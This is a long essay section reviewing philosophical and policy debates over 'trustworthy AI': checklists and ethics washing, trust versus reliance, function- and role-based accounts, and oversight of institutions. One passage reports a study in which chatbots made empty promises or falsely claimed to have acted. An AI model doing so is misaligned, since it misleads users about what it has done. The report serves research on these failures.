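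An inspector therefore has to decide only whether a system meets specific requirements, such as those on data and human oversight, not whether it is trustworthy. The vagueness of "trustworthy" does little harm to enforcement, but it can do more in advertising, where a buyer may see the word without learning what the requirements are.

### A loose word that people can share

Some researchers think the lack of an agreed definition is useful. They borrow the idea of a "boundary object" from the sociology of science, where Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described it in 1989. A boundary object is something that several groups use in different ways but with enough common structure for them to work together on it.

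Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026), in *The epistemologies of trust*, apply this idea to trust in AI. They developed their argument from discussions among the leaders of interdisciplinary institutes at George Washington University, and distinguish four worldviews:

- On the technocratic view, trust is a matter of measurement. An engineer would ask for the triage tool's error rates.
- On the relational view, trust depends on human agency and a social contract. A nurse might ask who answers for a bad recommendation.
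- On the critical view, trust has to be set against power. A patients' group might ask who benefits when the hospital tells people to trust its software.
- On the pragmatic view, trust comes from ordinary checking. A doctor might compare the tool's recommendations with what happened to last week's patients.

Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), a university news item, identifies Joubin with the relational view that trust arises between people and an application and is not simply a property of the machine. *The epistemologies of trust* attributes the missing definition to these different outlooks, which technical work would not remove. It proposes a framework that would keep all four views and acknowledge that they contradict one another.

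Tropmann-Frick and colleagues reached a similar position after specialists in computer science, sociology, philosophy and law each described trust from their own discipline's perspective. The computer scientist looked for measurable properties, while the philosopher thought it misleading to speak of trusting AI and preferred to speak of relying on it. The group proposes trust as a "boundary concept" that would let the disciplines cooperate without agreeing.

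The same group defends the word with some reservations. It admits that using the word in several senses "handicaps efforts to design, assess, and govern AI systems responsibly", and it prefers the term "responsible AI" for its own work, partly because "trustworthiness" suggests something engineers can measure in a machine.

Whether a loose definition of trust helps depends on what people use the word for. If a hospital invited nurses, lawyers, engineers and patients to discuss whether they trust a triage tool, it would learn less by imposing the engineers' definition at the start. But when the hospital signs a contract for the tool, it needs to specify a maximum error rate and a deadline for fixing faults, so that the supplier cannot reasonably excuse a missed target by saying that trust means different things in different disciplines.

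### Why these items?

Making every item precise would not answer the complaint that the list is unexplained. Even if a list identified all and only the trustworthy systems, someone could still ask why it worked. They could ask why explainability is on the list and transparency is not or, if both are there, what they have in common that makes them matter for trust.

Without an explanation of why its items make a system trustworthy, a checklist may fit only the familiar cases its writers had in mind. People could trust an unusual system that meets every item but is dangerous in some new way, or reject one that lacks an item it doesn't need. The list may also describe a system that is merely reliable, while philosophers who distinguish reliability from trustworthiness suggest that trustworthiness requires something more. Some philosophers look for the missing explanation in the obligations that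 come with a system's function.

The EU expert group gave some reasons for its requirements by tracing them to ethical principles and fundamental rights. These reasons explain why the requirements are good things to ask of a system, but not why meeting them makes a system worthy of trust. For example, it is good to ask a system to limit its energy use, but doing so doesn't make the system more worthy of trust.

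Alglave (2026), in *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done*, fears that the AI industry will trivialise trust, much as advertisers trivialised love by asking people whether they "love" their ovens. Alglave is particularly concerned about agentic systems, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Alglave's own proposal is another list, consisting of ten "trust pillars": suitability, provenance, checkability, relevance, accountability, delegation limits, legibility, contestability, redress and survivability. Alglave adds that there may be more or fewer than ten.

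Delegation limits restrict what a system may do or pass on to other programs without permission. The EU's list, which was finished before agents became common, has no separate heading for them. Anyone who wants to add them needs a reason from outside the list.

Alglave does supply one, by starting with a particular person and task. A grandmother who is not good with technology uses an AI agent to renew her passport. Suitability means her application reaches the passport office and nobody else. Delegation limits mean the agent doesn't quietly start collecting unrelated data, and survivability means staff can process the application by hand if the system fails. Each item addresses something that could go wrong when this person trusts this system with this task. This is close to the three-place form of trust (A trusts B to do X), and it gives a better reason for including an item than its presence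 on earlier lists. The method is less helpful for choosing a single list for every system, since a different user and task might lead to different items.

Many empirical studies of trust in AI also failed to develop theoretical models or hypotheses. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), which reports this finding, asks whether "trust" is "simply a convenient word". Bareis, in *The trustification of AI*, likewise argues that neither academics nor policymakers sufficiently understand what talk of trustworthy AI implies.

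A regulator might reply that it doesn't need a theory. Food inspectors check kitchens for working refrigerators and mice without a theory of what makes a kitchen good, and people are safer as a result. Much of the AI list can be used the same way. A hospital can test the triage tool for bias without an agreed explanation of how fairness relates to trust. The lack of a theory causes trouble mainly when two items conflict or a new kind of system appears, because people then need to know what the items are for.

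### Ticking boxes

A developer can follow a clear and well-explained list without caring whether the system is any good. Reinhardt draws on the ethicist Regina Ammicht Quinn, who distinguishes four ways of understanding ethics. One treats it as decoration for a finished product, and another as a box on a form ("Is it trustworthy? Check."). A third, more substantial way uses a longer checklist to guide the work, with separate questions about whether a system is transparent, robust, reliable and explainable. In the fourth, which Ammicht Quinn favours, people also examine their own assumptions, including that more trust is better.

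*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers handle the concept in papers from two conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), between 2018 and 2025. Excluding extended abstracts, 235 papers contained the word "trustworthiness". The review kept the 43 that contributed to understanding it and left out those that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it. Three researchers separately classified a quarter of the papers. Their agreement was moderate at first, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.91 after they discussed their differences and revised their work.

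Transparency appeared as a dimension of trustworthiness in 21 of the 43 papers, and accountability and explainability in 12 each. Robustness appeared in only four, and safety and reliability in three each. A nurse who wants to know whether the triage tool works would find little in these papers about the properties that matter most to that question.

The review also found that 34 of the 43 papers had no explicit verification or validation. Verification here means producing evidence that a system has the properties claimed for it, and validation means confirming this in real use. For the triage tool, a developer might verify its accuracy on old patient records and then validate it in a working emergency department. Of the nine papers that did include verification or validation, five used surveys, which are better for measuring what people think of a system than for checking whether those opinions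 are correct.

Mehrotra and colleagues count 34 papers without explicit verification or validation, almost four fifths of the total, but later write that "nearly half" neglected it. About a third of the papers were normative, meaning that they argued about how things ought to be, and nobody would expect a philosophical argument to include a field test. Even if all of these were among the 34, about 20 of the 29 or so empirical papers would still lack explicit verification or validation, a share that is smaller than the headline figure but still large.

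The evidence for a checklist mentality is weaker. Mehrotra and colleagues write that "many studies treat regulations as a checklist", but they did not classify papers on this point, so the remark is their interpretation. As examples, they refer to the papers they had listed as motivated by trust, not those motivated by regulation, which may be a mistake. About half of the papers were motivated at least partly by regulations or guidelines. That alone doesn't make them superficial, since a researcher can start with a legal requirement and study it in depth.

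The review is also limited because it covers only two conferences, AIES and FAccT. Both bring together computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, so they are a sensible place to look for a broad understanding of trustworthiness. But engineers may test robustness thoroughly and publish the results at technical conferences, perhaps without using the word "trustworthiness". Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that Western institutions have dominated both conferences. The review supports the conclusion that researchers who write about trustworthiness at these venues seldom check for it, but it provides little evidence about how companies behave.

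### Ethics washing and the case for compliance

Mehrotra and colleagues warn that a focus on compliance might encourage ethics washing, because an organisation can meet the procedural requirements without fixing the underlying problems. Ethics washing is an accusation about conduct, so it does not apply to a company that merely misunderstands a vague list. Reinhardt's concern extends to governments, where a call for more trust can sometimes take the place of strict law. She suggests that people may need "institutionalized forms of distrust", such as binding standards and compulsory audits, more than additional trust.

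Developers have a clear incentive for ethics washing. The developer of the triage tool could fill in the European assessment list in a few days, mention this in its brochure and leave the software unchanged. The expert group does not check the answers, and a hospital may not know which questions to ask. But the incentive does not prove that anyone has acted on it. Proof would require comparing what companies did before and after they adopted a list, or finding firms whose answers contradicted their practice. Neither Reinhardt nor Mehrotra and colleagues set out to do that.

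Checklists also have defenders among people who have to put the principles into practice. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), based on interviews with people in industry, found that companies widely accepted European principles in theory but lacked a clear way to carry them out. It proposes a practical checklist that turns the problems raised in the interviews into actions for an organisation. The checklist is meant to supplement formal standards, and users can adapt it to their own sector. This flexibility makes it more useful to a conscientious company, but also makes it easier for a less conscientious one to skip inconvenient items.

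Mehrotra and colleagues similarly concede that presenting trustworthiness as a matter of compliance can secure a budget for it when money and attention are short. They recommend that organisations use compliance as a practical starting point while building a culture that recognises AI's wider effects on society. An engineer at the triage company might ask for three months to find out whether the software underrates elderly patients, and the managers might refuse because no customer has complained. They are more likely to agree if the law requires the test. Even if they agree only to avoid a fine, elderly patients benefit if the engineer does the test properly and the company acts on the result.

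## Whether a machine can be trustworthy or only reliable

Some philosophers think that no list of requirements could make an AI system trustworthy, because a machine is the wrong kind of thing to be trustworthy. Their argument, the category objection, starts from the view that trust is reliance plus some extra factor:

1. A party can be trustworthy only if it can have goodwill towards the people who trust it, commit itself to them, or answer for what it does.
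2. AI systems can do none of these things.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy, although they can be reliable.

On this view, AI systems are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. It makes sense to ask whether a banker is untrustworthy, since he might be a swindler, but not whether software is. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) reject this argument in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, and compare the supposed mistake to ascribing colours to numbers. If the objection is right, a hospital with a bad triage tool can complain that the tool is inaccurate, but not that it is untrustworthy.

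### What machines lack

Thomas Metzinger, the member of the EU expert group who called trustworthy AI a marketing narrative, also called the idea "conceptual nonsense", because "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)", in a passage Freiman quotes in a review of the debate. He states the first premise bluntly, without naming the human quality that machines lack. He also has a practical worry, which is easier to assess, that good, robust AI makes the unethical behaviour of an unethical company or government more effective.

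Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that A trusts B to do X only if A is confident that B will do X, believes B is competent, is vulnerable to B, might feel betrayed if B failed, and believes B has the right kind of motive. AI systems can meet only the first three conditions. Passengers can be confident in a competent self-driving car, and they are vulnerable to it. But if the car fails, they can only be disappointed, and the car has no motives of the right kind. If the right motive is goodwill, Ryan objects that software can imitate concern but nothing matters to it. If the right motive is a commitment to the other party, he objects that someone who breaks such a commitment must be open to blame, and that the blame for a crash belongs to the people who made or used the car.

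On risk-assessment views of trust, AI systems easily qualify as trustworthy. Ryan makes the usual objection that these views describe only reliance, and borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but they would hardly say they trust him. The example works because the employer has bad motives, so it is less clear what it shows about a machine that has no motives.

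Joshua Hatherley's *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020) distinguishes trust from reliance by comparing a burglar with a patient. The burglar has noticed that a wealthy homeowner leaves at nine every Monday and returns at seven, and he relies on her to do it again. The patient relies on his family doctor of fifteen years to relieve his pain, but he also trusts her. Hatherley thinks we can only rely on AI systems, as the burglar relies on the homeowner or as we rely on the sun to rise, because they have no motives and cannot bear the obligations that trust creates. If a system missed a diagnosis and the patient died, we would look for someone to blame among its designers, the doctor and the hospital. Hatherley's account of trust therefore depends on both goodwill and answerability. He worries that doctors may have to defer to systems that outperform them, and that patients would then be relying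 on a machine where they used to trust a person.

*(E)-Trust and Its Function* (Pepijn Al, 2023) builds on Karen Jones's view that a trustworthy party treats being counted on as a reason to act, which makes depending on others less risky. This premise is closest to answerability in the list above. In a summary for general readers, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al points out that trusting a car does not make it less likely to break down, and that YouTube's recommendations don't improve because viewers trust them. Blaming Google Maps will not change its next route either.

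Al's version works better for parties that are not individual people. Dogs can respond to trust, and so can institutions, through the people who work in them. Al adds that a hospital whose staff did not care about their patients' trust would not be trustworthy even if its care were perfect. Some patients may find this too strict, but it gives a reason to treat hospitals and software differently, which Metzinger's remark does not.

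### Guide dogs, artificial legs and airlines

People already talk about trusting things, such as a phone battery to last through a run. This is the easiest reply to the claim that machines can only be reliable, but Durán and Pozzi regard the usage as figurative. We may say that we trust a lamp to light up, but it would be odd to expect loyalty from it, or an apology from a car that won't start.

According to Freiman's review, Braun, Bleher and Hummel defend the idea of trustworthy AI by pointing to trust in guide dogs, institutions and prostheses. Al can accept the first two, but not prostheses such as an artificial leg. Someone walking downstairs on an artificial leg is vulnerable and expects it to hold, but the leg cannot respond to that vulnerability or expectation. Whether the person trusts the leg or only relies on it seems to depend on which theory of trust one already holds.

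Another reply is that trust in AI must be possible because some people do trust AI systems. The objection can accept this if it is about whether machines are trustworthy, not whether people can trust them. People can trust a machine, just as they can be angry with a printer, but Ryan would say that their trust is misplaced. Starke and colleagues, in *Intentional machines*, separate the claim that we cannot trust AI from the claim that we should not, and defend trust in medical AI against both. Zanotti and colleagues describe this defence as weakening the notion of intention until a machine can have one. This gives machines something closer to motives, but the weaker the notion becomes, the less it resembles what Hatherley meant.

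Zanotti and colleagues mention the option of treating "trustworthy" as a metaphor when it is applied to AI systems. On this view, the metaphor is apt because AI systems share some important features with trustworthy people. This keeps the word but concedes that AI systems are not literally trustworthy.

Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani place AI in a network of people and artefacts. They draw on the philosopher Margaret Walker, who observed that trust need not be directed at a particular person. Airline passengers who get poor service may resent the airline without knowing which employee was at fault. Similarly, a buyer on eBay deals with technical staff, developers and software, and Buechner and Tavani think the buyer can trust the whole arrangement, including its artificial parts.

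Ryan replies that the buyer trusts the company and relies on its website. He seems right that the example doesn't settle the matter, since trusting a hospital doesn't make each of its trolleys trustworthy. Tavani also concedes a good deal in another example, in which a robot driver refuses to run a red light although its owner's wife urgently needs a hospital. The owner feels let down, but Tavani accepts that it would be unfair to say the robot had betrayed him.

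### A separate notion with a shared core

Zanotti and colleagues accept that AI systems have no goodwill or moral obligations, and propose two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. They think a single notion general enough to cover both would lose what is distinctive about each. Both notions still require the trusted party to be reliable, but reliability is not enough. In both cases, the person who trusts is vulnerable and wants some further guarantee.

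Their example of trust between people is climbing a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie might get distracted or let go on purpose. Jessie's moral obligation not to let the climber fall makes the risk easier to accept, though it doesn't protect against a broken rung. With AI, this guarantee comes from ethical constraints on how people design and use the system, such as fairness, reasonable transparency and human oversight.

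They illustrate this with software that detects skin cancer. In tests, some systems match or outperform human specialists, but some do markedly worse on dark skin. The systems' workings are opaque, and it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis or how far a treatment plan should depend on the software.

Some of these problems show better than others that reliability is not enough. If the software misses cancers on dark skin, it is unreliable for patients with dark skin, and a critic can say so without mentioning trust. Opacity and unclear responsibility are better examples, because a system could be accurate for everyone and still have both. The guarantee is also weaker than Jessie's. Jessie would wrong the climber by letting go, but if an oversight procedure fails, the software has not wronged the patient, though somebody may have. The separate notion therefore avoids the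 category objection only while people remember that it is separate.

### Obligations that come from functions

Simion and Kelp reject the first premise. They think philosophers have modelled trustworthiness too closely on human psychology. In their view, we can sensibly ask whether a factory robot is trustworthy, and learning that it has no goodwill would not settle the question. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that an AI system's obligations come from its functions.

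On their account, a system is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its function-based obligation to do that task. The closer it comes to this, the more trustworthy it is. When someone calls a system "trustworthy" without qualification, the context determines which tasks matter and how close the system must come. A hospital manager and a patient might therefore use different standards for the same triage tool.

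An artefact can acquire a function in two ways. Its design function is whatever its designers intended it to do. Its etiological function comes from the history of its type. For example, people still make knives partly because earlier knives were useful for cutting. So even a knife that somebody deliberately made blunt has the etiological function of cutting.

The difference between a system's design and the reason such systems exist matters when the design is bad. Suppose a developer designs a cancer-detection system to crash whenever it receives an image of a common tumour. Cancer-detection systems exist because they detect tumours, and Simion and Kelp give this history priority over the design, so on their view the system is not trustworthy even though it works as intended. They would also deny that a triage tool that underrates serious illnesses is trustworthy, whatever its developer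 intended.

They use the same case against basing machine trustworthiness on commitments, as Katherine Hawley does for people. If a system's commitments are whatever its designers intended, the crashing system keeps all of them. Hawley also allows people to be trustworthy by avoiding commitments they might not keep, so applying her account to machines would make a self-driving car that refused every trip count as trustworthy.

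On the functional account, an item belongs on a list of requirements because the system needs it to meet its obligations. A credit-scoring system, for example, should be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. Simion and Kelp doubt that a diagnostic system owes patients much explanation, since lay people would understand little of it.

Defenders of the category objection could answer that this account describes only reliability at the right job. That is partly fair. The account requires more than working as designed, but a knife has obligations of this kind too, and nobody blames a knife. *Trustworthy* here means less than it does for a doctor. Simion and Kelp would accept this, since they think different kinds of things have different obligations. A commentary, *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, finds that they largely succeed but questions their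 reliance on obligations generated by functions.

### A feed that does its job

Rune Nyrup accepts that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, but denies that a system's functions supply the right obligations. His main counterexample is the recommender system, which chooses the next video or post on a social media platform. Companies design these systems to keep people watching or buying, and their success at this is a large part of why they continue to exist. They therefore fulfil both their design function and their etiological function, and the account classes them as trustworthy. But some keep people watching by encouraging compulsive use, making them angry, or leading them to more and more extreme material, and so reliably work against the interests of the users who depend on them.

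His second example is a credit-scoring system that is accurate on average but less accurate for a small minority. This can happen even when the data represent everyone correctly, because treating a small group as noise is sometimes the most efficient way to raise average accuracy. The lender loses little from these errors, so the system still does what lenders use it for.

Nyrup considers two ways Simion and Kelp could add "avoids polarising people" to a recommender's functions. If functions come from the designers' intentions, a feed can polarise people and still count as trustworthy, as long as its designers never intended it to avoid doing so. Worse, a feed whose designers tried to reduce polarisation and managed it only slightly would wrongly count as less trustworthy than one built purely to hold attention, because only the first would fail one of its functions. If functions come from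 a system's history, Simion and Kelp must claim that such systems survive because users prefer feeds that do not polarise them, which Nyrup doubts. This approach would also make trustworthiness depend on what wins users' trust, so a system that survived by persuading people it was unbiased could count as more trustworthy for doing so, however biased it was.

Simion and Kelp could give a better reply, since their account of etiological functions mentions benefit. Cutting is the function of knives because it benefited the people who used them. If Simion and Kelp counted only benefits to the person who relies on the system, an addictive feed might not count as trustworthy. But the user's interests would then determine whether a system is trustworthy far more than its function would.

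The problem is clearer when trust is treated as a three-place relation, in which someone trusts something to do a particular thing. An advertiser can reasonably depend on the feed to hold people's attention, but a teenager who wants to watch one video before bed cannot reasonably depend on it to help them stop after one. Asking whether the feed performs its function leaves out whose purpose that function serves.

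### Obligations that come from social roles

Nyrup proposes treating AI systems as participants in social practices. A social practice, such as medical diagnosis, is a pattern of learned behaviour that lets people coordinate and hold one another to account. A system participates if it does something that counts as an action within the practice or contributes to what the human participants do. Its obligations come from the norms that *should* govern its role, including any changes its arrival brings about. He calls this "modest anthropocentrism" because it holds machines to standards like those for people in similar roles without requiring the machines to be conscious or morally responsible.

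In his medical example, a diagnosis is meant partly to help patients make informed choices about treatment. A system that cannot explain its diagnoses may still be trustworthy if doctors understand the patient's condition and can explain it. But if the doctors leave so much of the thinking to the system that they lose this understanding, the system acquires an obligation to explain. For a feed that selects news, we might similarly start from what we expect of an editor.

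The table compares the two accounts on four cases. In each, the system does what its designers intended.

| System | Trustworthy judged by its functions? | Trustworthy judged by its social role? |
|---|---|---|
| A triage tool that ranks patients accurately | Yes | Yes, if nurses can still do their part |
| A cancer detector that crashes on common tumours | No | No |
| A video feed that holds attention by making people angry | Yes | No |
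| An accurate diagnostic system that cannot explain itself, in a clinic where doctors no longer understand the diagnoses | Probably | No |

The role-based account gives better answers for the last two, but it is harder to apply because someone has to decide which norms should govern a role, and people disagree about what an editor, for example, owes readers. Nyrup first suggests choosing the norms that best allow the practice to achieve its overall social function. He admits this is only an approximation, because many practices partly serve unjust ends, and a system that fitted smoothly into one would not deserve to be called trustworthy. He thinks the account needs a moral theory but leaves open which one.

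### Why the dispute persists

In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) finds it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate over whether AI can be trusted or only relied on is still going on. He traces this partly to how philosophers set up the problem. Most take an account of trust between people and ask whether it fits machines, often without defending that choice of starting point. They also don't agree on an account of trust between people, and each account works for typical cases but fails for others. Theories that treat trust as a rational assessment don't fit a frightened child who trusts a parent, while theories based on goodwill don't fit colleagues who care only about one another's competence. Experiments have not settled the debate either, because researchers measure trust in many different ways.

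Zanotti and colleagues add a further reason, which is that philosophers disagree about which relationships count as trust as well as about what trust is. They therefore have no neutral set of examples for testing their theories, and end up arguing from conflicting intuitions. The artificial leg illustrates this problem.

Ferrario suggests starting from reliance, which everyone agrees is possible with machines, and asking how much trust each instance of reliance involves. Trust is higher when the person spends less time and effort monitoring the system, and when they expect to gain more from relying on it, which depends partly on their confidence that it will succeed. In his example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses AI to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. But he also rereads the documentation, interrupts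 other doctors for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. He relies on the system as appropriately as his colleagues do, but trusts it less. On this account, a trustworthy system has capabilities that give people good reason to rely on it with a high level of trust.

Hatherley had criticised an earlier version of this idea, in which Ferrario and two co-authors defined simple trust as relying on medical AI without updating one's beliefs about it. In *Data over dialogue* (2025), Hatherley objects that they gave no reason why monitoring should separate trust from reliance. He prefers the view that we trust only those towards whom we can take a "participant stance", which roughly means treating them as people who can wrong us. Ferrario's newer article does give a reason, which is that people want reliance to be efficient and his measure captures that.

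This is a good reason to study monitoring, but a weaker reason to call the result trust. Ferrario's account implies that Stan the burglar trusts Jane more once he feels sure enough of her habits to stop watching her house. Ferrario could accept this, since he holds that all reliance involves some trust, but that answer will not persuade anyone who found Hatherley's example convincing. Ferrario expects that some scholars will always prefer the interpersonal conception, especially now that chatbots can be so persuasive and humanlike. He also acknowledges that nobody has systematically tested the quantitative model.

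### Agents that plan and make promises

Ryan and Al limit their arguments to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and Zanotti and colleagues set aside machines with consciousness and free will as conjecture. In Freiman's review, Margit Sutrop, a critic of trustworthy AI, accepts that people could trust a sufficiently human-like system. Many AI systems can now hold a conversation, make plans and use other software, so the second premise may no longer be true.

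Al's examples are the most dated. YouTube's recommendations may not respond to a viewer's trust, but when a user tells a chatbot "I'm counting on you," the words become part of its input and can change what it does next. A defender of Al would reply that a change in output is not enough, because a trustworthy friend treats our dependence as a reason to act. This reply is plausible, but it shifts the argument from what a system does to what goes on inside it, and critics cannot settle that question by pointing out that the system doesn't respond to trust.

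Agents also make what look like commitments. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied promises such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from chatbots that will not run again until the user writes. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or set-up could carry it out. They gave language models 293 requests for later action, in set-ups ranging from no tools to a scheduler, a memory or a way to hand the request to human staff. With no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open-weight models made empty promises or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of responses.

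A more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of cases, mostly because it declined or asked questions instead. The same model judged the replies in the study, including its own, so this figure should be treated with some caution. Even when a suitable tool was available, every model made some promises without using it. Telling the smaller models about their limits nearly halved their failures when they had no way to act, but made no difference when they had a scheduler.

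This bears on the category objection by showing that an agent's promise is poor evidence of a commitment, although better agents make fewer empty promises. Tang and colleagues treat a commitment as something the agent owes the user, but only in a technical sense. They check the agent's configuration to find out whether a promise is empty, and do not ask whether the agent cares about the user or whether anyone could fairly blame it. An agent that kept every promise would meet their standard but would not persuade Ryan.

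*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that agents that make their own decisions are responsible for their choices. It considers even a language model responsible for responding to a prompt, because "It doesn't have to." But the ability to refuse isn't enough to make a machine responsible, since a cash machine can refuse a withdrawal and nobody holds it responsible for paying out. The same work gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility", which is close to what Ryan and Hatherley wanted. So far, agents have weakened the claim that machines cannot respond to trust, but they have done less to show that a machine can have goodwill or deserve blame.

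### What the dispute changes for design

The two sides disagree more about what to call these systems than about how to build them. Hatherley describes the EU's project as "valuable" and wants to rename it "reliable AI". Ryan wants companies to prevent harm and to be accountable when they fail to. Neither asks developers to ignore fairness or oversight.

Treating a system as only "reliable" could lead a design team to check too little. A recommender system can be reliable at holding attention while a user still has good reason to be wary of it. A critic can say that the system is unreliable for the user's purposes, or that the company behind it is untrustworthy. Either answer is reasonable, but both depend on whose interests the system serves, which a performance test would not show.

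A team that aimed only to make the triage tool reliable would measure how often it ranks patients correctly, preferably for each group of patients. Zanotti and colleagues would also want nurses to be able to question a recommendation and know who is responsible for it. Nyrup's account adds a check on whether nurses who use the tool for years can still judge urgency without it. If they can't, the same software must meet a higher standard than on the day the hospital installed it. Al's account suggests making it clear which people patients can hold responsible, since the tool cannot respond to their trust.

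It is harder to say whether the word "trustworthy" misleads the public. Ryan thinks that it makes machines seem more human than they are, devalues trust between people and diverts responsibility from developers. Freiman shares the concern about responsibility. Nyrup answers that people have long spoken of trustworthy data and trusty swords without supposing that a sword feels goodwill, but he accepts that AI differs from other artefacts because it takes over human tasks. He concludes that philosophers should develop better theories of trustworthiness, though the public is unlikely to read them.

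*Before and beyond trust*, by Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, objects to the wider effort to overcome a "public trust deficit" in medical AI, arguing that trust is at best an ineffective basis for the public's relationship with the technology. This criticism does not depend on the claim that machines can only be reliable, since public campaigns could aim at the wrong thing even if machines could be trustworthy.

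Finding out what people infer from the term "trustworthy AI" requires evidence as well as philosophical argument. A researcher could describe the same triage tool to some patients as trustworthy and to others as reliable, then ask both groups who would be to blame for a mistake. If the answers were the same, Ryan's concern about responsibility would be much weaker. If the patients who were told the tool was trustworthy blamed the hospital less, that would be a strong reason to change the label. Freiman expects policymakers to keep using the label either way.

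## Whether to judge the system or the organisations behind it

Some critics think policymakers have shifted their attention from organisations to products. In their view, people who talk about "trustworthy AI" ask whether a product deserves trust when they should ask about the companies that build it, the institutions that use it and the authorities that supervise both. If patients blamed a hospital less because someone had called its software trustworthy, their attention would have shifted in the same way.

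### From companies to products

Angel's *The Legal Life of Trust* traces how the object of trust changed as lawyers and officials turned from one digital technology to the next. Privacy scholars wanted companies that hold personal data to have fiduciary duties, similar to a lawyer's duty to act in a client's interest, so that users could trust them again. Social media platforms had their own "Trust & Safety" teams, which dealt with harmful content. In both fields, people were deciding whether to trust a company, a legal entity that a regulator can order to change its conduct.

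In AI policy, the question is usually whether to trust the system. Officials and executives speak as though software could earn trust by itself, and auditors reinforce this by testing how the system performs instead of how the company behaves. Ryan had already objected that such talk diverts responsibility from developers. Angel thinks it also narrows the meaning of two defining features of a trust relationship, unequal power and vulnerability. If people trust only the system, power is a matter of computing, and vulnerability is exposure to the system's mistakes. If they trust a company, its power includes its hold on a market and its influence on culture and politics, and they are also vulnerable to monopoly, manipulation and damage to democracy.

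Suppose the triage tool ranks every patient correctly, but after five years the nurses are out of practice at judging urgency without it, no rival product works with the hospital's records, and the supplier triples its price. An auditor who tested only the software would miss all of these problems.

Angel agrees with critics of the privacy proposals, who complained that fiduciary duties would make powerful data companies look legitimate without making them less powerful. Angel proposes examining the whole arrangement that allows such companies to develop and spread AI, rather than returning to the older debate about companies. That is a much larger subject than trust, and a competition authority could investigate the price rise without mentioning trust.

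The history is also slightly oversimplified. The EU expert group wrote, in a passage that Bareis quotes, that trustworthy AI includes "the trustworthiness of all actors and processes" around a system. The AI Act imposes duties on companies, and its first harmonised standard covers how a company manages its work. The shift towards judging systems is easier to see in research. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) sorted 172 papers that discussed trust in AI according to the ethical principles they raised. Transparency and explainability came up in 108 of them, and accountability in only 23.

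### Nobody certifies a "trustworthy plane"

Open Knowledge, a foundation that works on data literacy and algorithmic accountability, makes a similar complaint by comparing AI with aviation. Few passengers could tell a sound wing from a cracked one, so passengers rely on the pilots' training, the officials who oversee aircraft design, and legal safety standards. Trust matters a great deal to airlines, but engineers and regulators describe the plane itself more narrowly as "airworthy", which means that it is safe and complies with the law.

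On this view, calling AI trustworthy moves trust from the surrounding system of rules and inspectors to the tool. Open Knowledge does not dispute the EU's seven requirements, but counts only technical robustness and transparency as matters of technical performance. It places the other five, and transparency again, under oversight and accountability. A research team might make a breakthrough in explaining what a model does, but setting up inspections and a complaints process takes years and the cooperation of many organisations. When a single label covers both kinds of work, accountability becomes one more item on a list. The label can also cut short the discussion of whether to use a tool at all, and an official who trusts the tool effectively decides for everyone it affects.

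Aviation regulators judge the product itself when they issue a plane's airworthiness certificate. The comparison with aviation therefore suggests both judging products by specific standards and having an authority whose judgement others can believe.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the certifying authority matters. Regulators elsewhere had generally accepted planes that the American regulator had approved, because they trusted its oversight. After two 737 MAX crashes, authorities around the world asked to certify the plane themselves, even though it had a valid certificate, because they no longer trusted the people who had issued it.

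### Authority that people can see

Passengers choose to fly, but Knowles and Richards (2021) point out in *The Sanction of Authority* that most people never choose AI: "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." They argue that Mayer and colleagues' workplace model of trust, based on ability, benevolence and integrity, fails for the public at every stage. A patient cannot assess the triage tool, may not know the risks, and has no opportunity to refuse it. No one could realistically assess every system they encounter in a week.

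Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can only trust or distrust "AI-as-an-institution". By this they mean the rules that organisations have to follow and the resources for enforcing them, not the organisations themselves. Borrowing from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they identify three elements that have to work, and that people have to see working:

- Signs that people recognise, as they recognise a doctor by a white coat.
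- Norms that someone enforces, since a rule loses its legitimacy if people break it without punishment.
- Officials with enough power to act, who are themselves subject to checks.

An inspector might suspend a triage tool after finding that it underestimates how urgently elderly patients need care, publish the reasons and let the supplier appeal. Patients who read about this would learn that the tool was faulty, but also that somebody was checking. If this model of trust is right, news of a failure can support public trust as long as a penalty follows. A company that treats trust as a marketing problem would prefer to keep the failure quiet.

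The model is a theory built on other sociological theories. Visible authority can also mislead. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist without a medical qualification, and her patients saw the usual signs of a doctor. An inspectorate that gave press conferences but never examined any software might reassure people in the same way. Knowles and Richards guard against this by requiring documentation that outside auditors can check.

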